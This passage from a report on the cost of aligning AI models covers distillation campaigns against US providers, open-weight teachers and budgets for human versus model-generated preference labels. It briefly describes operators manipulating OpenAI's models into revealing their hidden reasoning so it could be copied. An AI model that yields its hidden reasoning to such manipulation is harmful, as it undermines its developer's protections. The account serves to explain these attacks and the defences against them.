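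In September, three federal security agencies went further in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named, and described distillation as the core of their strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data taken from American models. Some of the advisory's details are unreliable. For example, it lists GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek had copied by the middle of that year.

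*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially in open models. Moonshot has said that its Kimi K3 model improved through original design work, not copying.

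### Do the defences work?

Closed providers have made copying harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how the company stopped an operation that had begun by early July 2026. The operators manipulated conversations to make OpenAI's models reproduce their hidden reasoning, which is more useful for training than the answer alone because it shows how a model reached that answer. According to *Combatting adversarial distillation*, also from OpenAI, the company's defences now combine changes to model training with safeguards, detection and enforcement.

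There is some evidence that safeguards against distillation have an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, and that an anonymous source attributed this partly to better safeguards. However, 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, notes that Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, after the safeguards had tightened. Moonshot could evidently still make progress, but this doesn't show how much earlier models owed to copying. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad took effect on 19 November, so it will be hard to tell which measure causes any later delay.

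Martindale points out that account bans don't stop a company from buying other people's conversations with a model from third parties. These would be much like the shared ChatGPT conversations that Gudibande and colleagues used.

The defences can also affect customers who follow the rules. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make the answers less useful for training. A research group wrongly suspected of copying might unknowingly train on spoiled data. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because copiers exploited those routes most often. Customers who use these routes also have the most to gain from cheap distillation. Anthropic says it designs its countermeasures to avoid harming legitimate customers.

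### Open-weight teachers

A team can avoid most of these problems by choosing a teacher whose weights anyone can download. It can then get the probabilities for every token, keep the same version for years and send no data to a provider.

A licence can still restrict how a team uses the teacher's output. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence in 2025 and expressly allowed distillation, and Alibaba released Qwen3 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta's Llama 2 licence was stricter and prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models. Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1, but anyone who distributes the resulting model has to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Terms can change between versions of a model, so a team needs to read the licence for the version it downloads.

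Open models trail closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each leading open model's score on a common index and found when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

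Public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. All these figures measure capability, and a model that is three months behind in coding can be much further behind, or ahead, in how it handles a dangerous request.

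A few months' lag probably matters little for ordinary alignment work, since open models have long been able to write a polite refusal or compare two summaries. Interconnects notes that the cost of a task falls sharply once a permissively licensed open model can do it.

Open weights don't always mean a lower bill, however. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Willison notes is the same price as OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.1 Sol. Running a large teacher oneself can also be expensive. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so at 2 bytes each its weights take up 2,200 GB and need at least 28 chips with 80 GB of memory. At $2.80 an hour per chip, that costs $78 an hour. For $100, Kimi's hosted interface provides 10 million output tokens, about as many as Alpaca's dataset contains. A small team will usually do better with a hosted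 model or a much smaller teacher.

A team that uses another company's weights may also be drawn into a dispute over how that model was trained. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If so, a student of Kimi K3 indirectly learns some of Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's terms bind the customers who accepted them, so the team is probably in a stronger legal position than Moonshot, but American sanctions on Moonshot could still make its models risky for a business to use.

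### Who will pay for the next teacher?

If rivals can copy a well-behaved model cheaply, the developer that paid for the human data keeps less of its value. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes data as non-rival, because one person's use leaves just as much for others, and only partly excludable, because an owner can restrict access but copies are easy to make. A developer can keep its preference labels private, but it has to show customers the behaviour those labels produced.

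A simple model shows how this can discourage spending:

**developer's gain = monthly advantage × months before rivals catch up − cost of the data**

Suppose a developer spends $10 million on human data and earns an extra $2.5 million a month from it until a rival's model behaves as well. The developer breaks even if its lead lasts four months. If rivals copy the behaviour after three months, it loses $2.5 million. A developer that expects this has no commercial reason to buy the data, even if users of all the models would together gain far more than $10 million.

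Spending on human data hasn't collapsed so far. Mercor's revenue kept growing quickly in 2026 while the disputes over copying got worse. Nobody knows what laboratories would have spent if copying had been impossible, and most of Mercor's work is on professional skills. But its growth suggests that the lead a laboratory gets from human data is still worth paying for.

One reason developers still pay for alignment may be that rivals can copy it only in part. A rival sees answers only to the prompts it sends, and gets neither the labels nor the reward model. It also has to start again when the original improves. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release during MiniMax's campaign. A developer also has reasons to pay for alignment that don't depend on being ahead of rivals, such as avoiding lawsuits or keeping the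 trust of business customers.

A rival that copies a model's good refusals makes its own model safer, so some copying would be welcome on safety grounds. Anthropic, however, says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Both outcomes are possible, depending on what the copier asks the original model for. Gudibande and colleagues trained student models on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and the students learned to decline toxic requests. A dataset collected only to teach coding contains few refusals, so a student trained on it has little chance to learn them.

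When everyone can copy a good, the usual solution is to pay for it jointly. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point to data that governments, research programmes and volunteers already provide for free, such as the Protein Data Bank in biology. No public collection of human preference data is of comparable standing. NVIDIA gives away its HelpSteer datasets, but it can afford to because it sells chips to the people who train on them.

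## What different teams should buy: three worked budgets

The three budgets in this section apply the cost equation to a university group, a company and a frontier laboratory, which can sensibly buy different things at the same prices. Most of the unit prices come from published sources. The numbers of runs, weeks and staff are illustrative assumptions that a real team would replace with its own.

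Suppose each team wants 100,000 preference labels for a round of training. With mixed labeling, people label 6% of the pairs, as in RLTHF, and a model labels the rest.

| Who labels | Human label at $1 | Human label at $5 | Human label at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Mixture | $6,940 | $30,940 | $60,940 |
| Model, at $0.01 a label | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

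Chip rental prices also vary a lot. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100 chips rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The cloud provider Nebius raised its list price to $4.50 that month, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November median of $1.60 for a group of chips that includes the A100 and H100. The budgets use $2.80 an hour for an H100, as before, and $1.60 for an A100.

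### A university group with $10,000

Human labels for all 100,000 pairs would cost at least ten times this group's whole budget. The mixture would cost $6,940 even at $1 a label, which leaves enough for evaluation and about one training run. The group should therefore get nearly all its labels from a model and save its human labels for checking.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with PPO on two public preference datasets. Each run took four H100s one to two days, or 96 to 192 GPU-hours, which costs about $270 to $540. The budget therefore assumes $400 a run for computing, and it allows $1 for each human judgement.

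| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 100,000 preference labels from a model | $1,000 |
| 1,000 human labels to check the model's labels | $1,000 |
| Ten PPO runs | $4,000 |
| 1,600 human comparisons, half of them midway | $1,600 |
| Human review of 1,000 safety tests | $1,000 |
| Reserve | $1,400 |
| **Total** | **$10,000** |

The same budget would cover more runs if they were shorter. Dubois and colleagues found that PPO worked best after 40 to 80 steps, which took less than two hours on eight A100s. At $1.60 per GPU-hour, such a run costs under $26.

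Small groups have recently finished whole projects outside alignment for less than $10,000. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training a research agent for about $1,700, including $180 for calls to other models, and puts the cost of a comparable earlier project at more than $30,000. In *R2-Write* (2026), which trains models to revise their own writing, the data cost $133 and training took 620 A100-hours, or about $990 at $1.60 an hour. Grading the main benchmarks with a model cost less than $5, much less than human evaluation would have cost.

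Published cost estimates like these tend to leave out waste. *RubricEM* (2026) says its estimate of teacher costs excludes rejected examples, retries and searches. Its main training run also ended early, after machines repeatedly hung and the cluster went to other users. The $1,400 reserve is for such problems, and is probably too small for a first-time team.

Staff time doesn't appear in the table because the university already pays for it. At an assumed $5,000 a month, three months of a doctoral student's time would cost $15,000, more than everything else together. The work is feasible for one person. In Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model*, one researcher reproduced the main stages of a modern training pipeline on a single machine in weeks. Renting a machine with eight H100s costs $538 a day, so $10,000 would pay for less than 19 days. The group should rent chips only when its data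 is ready, because leaving the machine idle for two weeks would use up three quarters of the budget.

### A company adapting an open-weight model

Suppose a company wants a 70-billion-parameter model to follow the company's rules, such as when a customer-service assistant should refuse a refund or pass a conversation to a person. The company should first put the rules in the prompt of an existing open-weight model and test the answers. If the answers are good, it can train the model to behave the same way without the rules in the prompt, as SELF-ALIGN did, and needs no preference labels.

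With a 1,700-token set of rules and 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the FLOP rules give about 55 GPU-hours for reading the set, writing the answers and training on them once, which would cost about $155 at $2.80 an hour. Real chips would take longer, but even ten times as much computing would cost less than the human checks.

If the prompted model isn't good enough, the company may need preference labels and reinforcement learning. Roitman's example of RLHF at this scale uses 8,000 A100-hours, which would cost $12,800 at $1.60 an hour. Human labels would cost between 8 and 78 times as much as this run. Replacing them with a model's labels saves between $99,000 and $999,000. Replacing reinforcement learning with a method that needs a tenth of the compute saves $11,520.

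Most teams need more than one run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computing behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from Ai2. Experiments, failed runs and other development work took more than 91% of the GPU-hours in every stage after the base model. Together, these stages took almost 13 times as much computing as their final runs alone. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a range of 10 to 100 times for developing a new recipe.

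If human labels cost $1 each, a tenfold cut in computing costs would save more than replacing the labels once the company had done the equivalent of about nine full-size runs. At $5 a label, it would take about 43 runs. A company that follows an established recipe would therefore save more by replacing the labels, but one that invents its own might save more on computing. Roitman suggests spending about $200 to test the reward model and fix errors on an 8-billion-parameter model before paying for the large one.

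The company's budget assumes two full-size runs and ten small ones. It also assumes:

- **Human judgements** cost $5 each, because the labellers have to learn the company's rules.
- **Evaluation** takes 2,000 human comparisons and a human review of 3,000 safety tests.
- **Staff** are two engineers, who together cost $10,000 a week.
- **Time** is 6 weeks with a model's labels, 10 with the mixture and 14 with human labels.
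- **Delay** costs $10,000 for each week after the sixth, in benefits the company gets later.

| Item | People | Mixture | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 labels | $500,000 | $30,940 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 human labels to check the model's | – | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Computing | $27,600 | $27,600 | $27,600 |
| Evaluation | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Staff | $140,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Delay | $80,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
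| **Total** | **$772,600** | **$228,540** | **$118,600** |

Using the mixture costs nearly twice as much as using the model's labels. About $30,000 of the difference is for labels, and the other $80,000 comes from the four extra weeks. With a model's labels, staff are the largest item and labels are less than 1% of the total, so a cheaper judge would save the company little.

### A frontier laboratory with no stronger teacher

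A frontier laboratory can't copy a better-behaved model if none exists. It can train a very large internal model and distil smaller ones from it, which Lambert describes as common, but it still has to align the large one by some other method. It also trains in rounds. According to Interconnects, Meta's post-training for Llama 3 took six rounds, and the best models from each were the starting point for the next.

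If the laboratory needs fresh labels in each of six rounds, it needs 600,000 in total. These would cost $6 million from people at $10 each, about $366,000 with the mixture, and $6,000 from a model.

Olmo 3 is again a guide to compute costs. By Morrison and colleagues' figures, all its training after the base model, including development, took about 1.78 million GPU-hours, or about $5 million at $2.80 an hour. Much of that compute went to reasoning models trained with automatically checked answers. Excluding the stages they shared, the final run for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 96,561 GPU-hours, and the ordinary assistant took 7,128. The reasoning model's rollouts were far longer, averaging more than 10,000 tokens.

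The budget assumes the laboratory spends $5 million on computing in each round, which is probably low for a frontier model. Each round also includes 10,000 expert judgements for evaluation at $100 apiece. The team has 50 people, who each cost $10,000 a week. Each week of delay to the release costs another $0.6 million, close to the $2.5 million a month in the earlier example of a developer's lead. The six rounds take 18 weeks with a model's labels, 24 with the mixture and 30 with human labels.

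| Item, in millions | People | Mixture | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 labels | $6.0 | $0.4 | less than $0.1 |
| Computing | $30.0 | $30.0 | $30.0 |
| Evaluation | $6.0 | $6.0 | $6.0 |
| Staff | $15.0 | $12.0 | $9.0 |
| Later release | $7.2 | $3.6 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$64.2** | **$52.0** | **$45.0** |

Human labels are less than a tenth of the first total, and even less of what a laboratory spends overall. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion. Six million dollars is about 0.1% of that. Staff may account for more of the cost than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* estimates that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

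On these assumptions, the mixture costs $7 million more than using only a model's labels. If better behaviour earns the laboratory $2.5 million a month, the mixture must extend the laboratory's lead over rivals by about three months to pay for itself. Labelling everything by hand would have to extend the lead by almost eight months. The laboratory should probably buy human labels for the cases its own model judges badly and start collecting them before the previous round ends to reduce the delay.

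### Which assumption changes the decision

The company's choice is the least obvious of the three, so it is the most useful to test. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption changed | People | Mixture | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $772,600 | $228,540 | **$118,600** |
| Human judgements cost $1 | $352,600 | $180,540 | **$94,600** |
| Human judgements cost $10 | $1,297,600 | $288,540 | **$148,600** |
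| A model's label costs $0.53 | $772,600 | $277,420 | **$170,600** |
| Four rounds, with all costs repeated | $3,090,400 | $914,160 | **$474,400** |
| A missed safety failure costs $10 million | $922,600 | **$378,540** | $418,600 |

Labelling with a model is the cheapest option even at 53 cents a label, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra with long reasoning. Its labels would have to cost about $6.55 each for the total to match that of human labelling. More rounds increase the savings but don't change the order of the three options. Chip prices can't change the order either, because all three use the same computing.

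Only the cost of a missed failure changes the decision. The last row assumes a 3% chance that the company releases a model with a serious fault if it relies on a model's labels, and a 1.5% chance if people label some or all of the pairs. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the true gap could be zero. With the assumed gap of 1.5 percentage points, the mixture becomes the cheapest option once a failure costs more than about $7.3 million:

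$109,940 ÷ 0.015 ≈ $7.3 million

A bank or hospital might face losses on that scale, while a company whose assistant recommends films probably wouldn't.

The company could also spend the extra $109,940 on testing. At $5 each, that would buy almost 22,000 more human reviews of the finished model's answers, raising the total from 3,000 to about 25,000. If all the answers were safe, the company could be 95% confident that the failure rate on such prompts was below about 0.012%, instead of 0.1%. Testing is probably the better purchase when the company knows what kind of failure it is looking for. Human training labels are more useful against faults the company hasn't thought to test for, but only if the labellers notice them.

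### What faster labels are worth

Waiting for labels costs a team experiments as well as wages. If each experiment needs new labels and the team does one at a time, then

**number of experiments = time available ÷ (time to get labels + time to train and test)**

According to Lambert's book, post-training the original 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took only a couple of weeks. A team that spends two weeks training and six weeks waiting for labels in each experiment can finish four experiments in 32 weeks. With labels that arrive overnight, it can finish 14. If each experiment has a 20% chance of producing a useful improvement, the chance of finding at least one is 59% with four experiments and 96% with 14.

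Fast labeling matters most to teams with short training runs. If training and testing took six months, getting labels overnight would shorten each experiment by less than a fifth. A small group that can finish a PPO run in two hours could try a new set of written principles almost every day.

A model can even supply its judgements during training. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents rather than aligning assistants. Its training step took 512 seconds when a commercial model supplied the annotations and 506 seconds when a small local model did. Generating rollouts took up about three quarters of the step. In an earlier measurement, a step took 1,259 seconds because too many requests were queuing for the commercial model. A team that depends on somebody else's model should therefore test it under full load before renting many chips.

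Running more experiments also makes it more likely that the top score is inflated by luck. Lambert's book reports that scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, vary between repeated runs of the same model with a standard deviation of 0.88 points. If a team tests 14 equally good models once each and picks the highest score, that score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and the team would mistake luck for progress. It should retest its best few models before choosing one.

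### Why buy human labels only for evaluation

A team that trains entirely on a model's labels still needs to check whether they are right, which it can do with a few hundred to a thousand human labels held out of training. If the model agrees with people on 75% of 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points. With 200 pairs it is 6 points, which is enough to spot a bad model but not to choose between two good ones.

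At $5 a label, 1,000 labels cost $5,000, or about $360 for each of 14 experiments. The team can use the labels to compare judges, revise the judge's instructions and check a new version of the judge when a provider retires the old one. The labels don't cover a newly trained model's answers, so the team also needs new human comparisons to rate the models it might release.

A beginner also gets more from human labels by using them as a test set. Lambert warns that a team needs a robust training recipe before it can use human preference data, and Hugging Face's experience with its six-week contract supports this. A test set is useful from the first day because the team needs only a judge to test.

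### Questions to ask before buying

A team can work through four questions in order and stop spending time on options that an early answer rules out.

1. **Is there a teacher that already behaves as wanted?** The team should write its rules into the prompt of two or three candidate models, collect answers to a few hundred realistic requests and have people grade them. If one does well, the team can distil its answers and may not need preference labels. If none does, a model may still be able to recognise the better of two answers, which is enough for AI feedback. Otherwise people have to supply the labels.
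2. **May the team use it?** The provider's terms or the model's licence must allow the team to train on the output and release the result in the way it plans. If they don't, the team should look for an open-weight teacher and repeat the first test, since the replacement may behave differently.
3. **Can the team detect the teacher's errors?** Errors of tone or needless refusals are easy for ordinary labellers to see, so a small human check is usually enough. Errors in medical or legal advice may need experts, and a hidden trait may escape them too. The harder the errors are to detect and the more a failure would cost, the more the team should spend on human labels and safety tests.
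4. **How often will the work be repeated?** For a single project, a team should buy from an existing model and avoid building anything it won't reuse. If it expects to retrain every few months, written principles, grading criteria and a tested judge become worth paying for. So do reusable datasets. In *Writing-RL* (2025), for example, calls to several models for reference answers cost $609 once, and later training runs could use the same answers for nothing. A laboratory that plans to train a whole family of models can consider building its own teacher.
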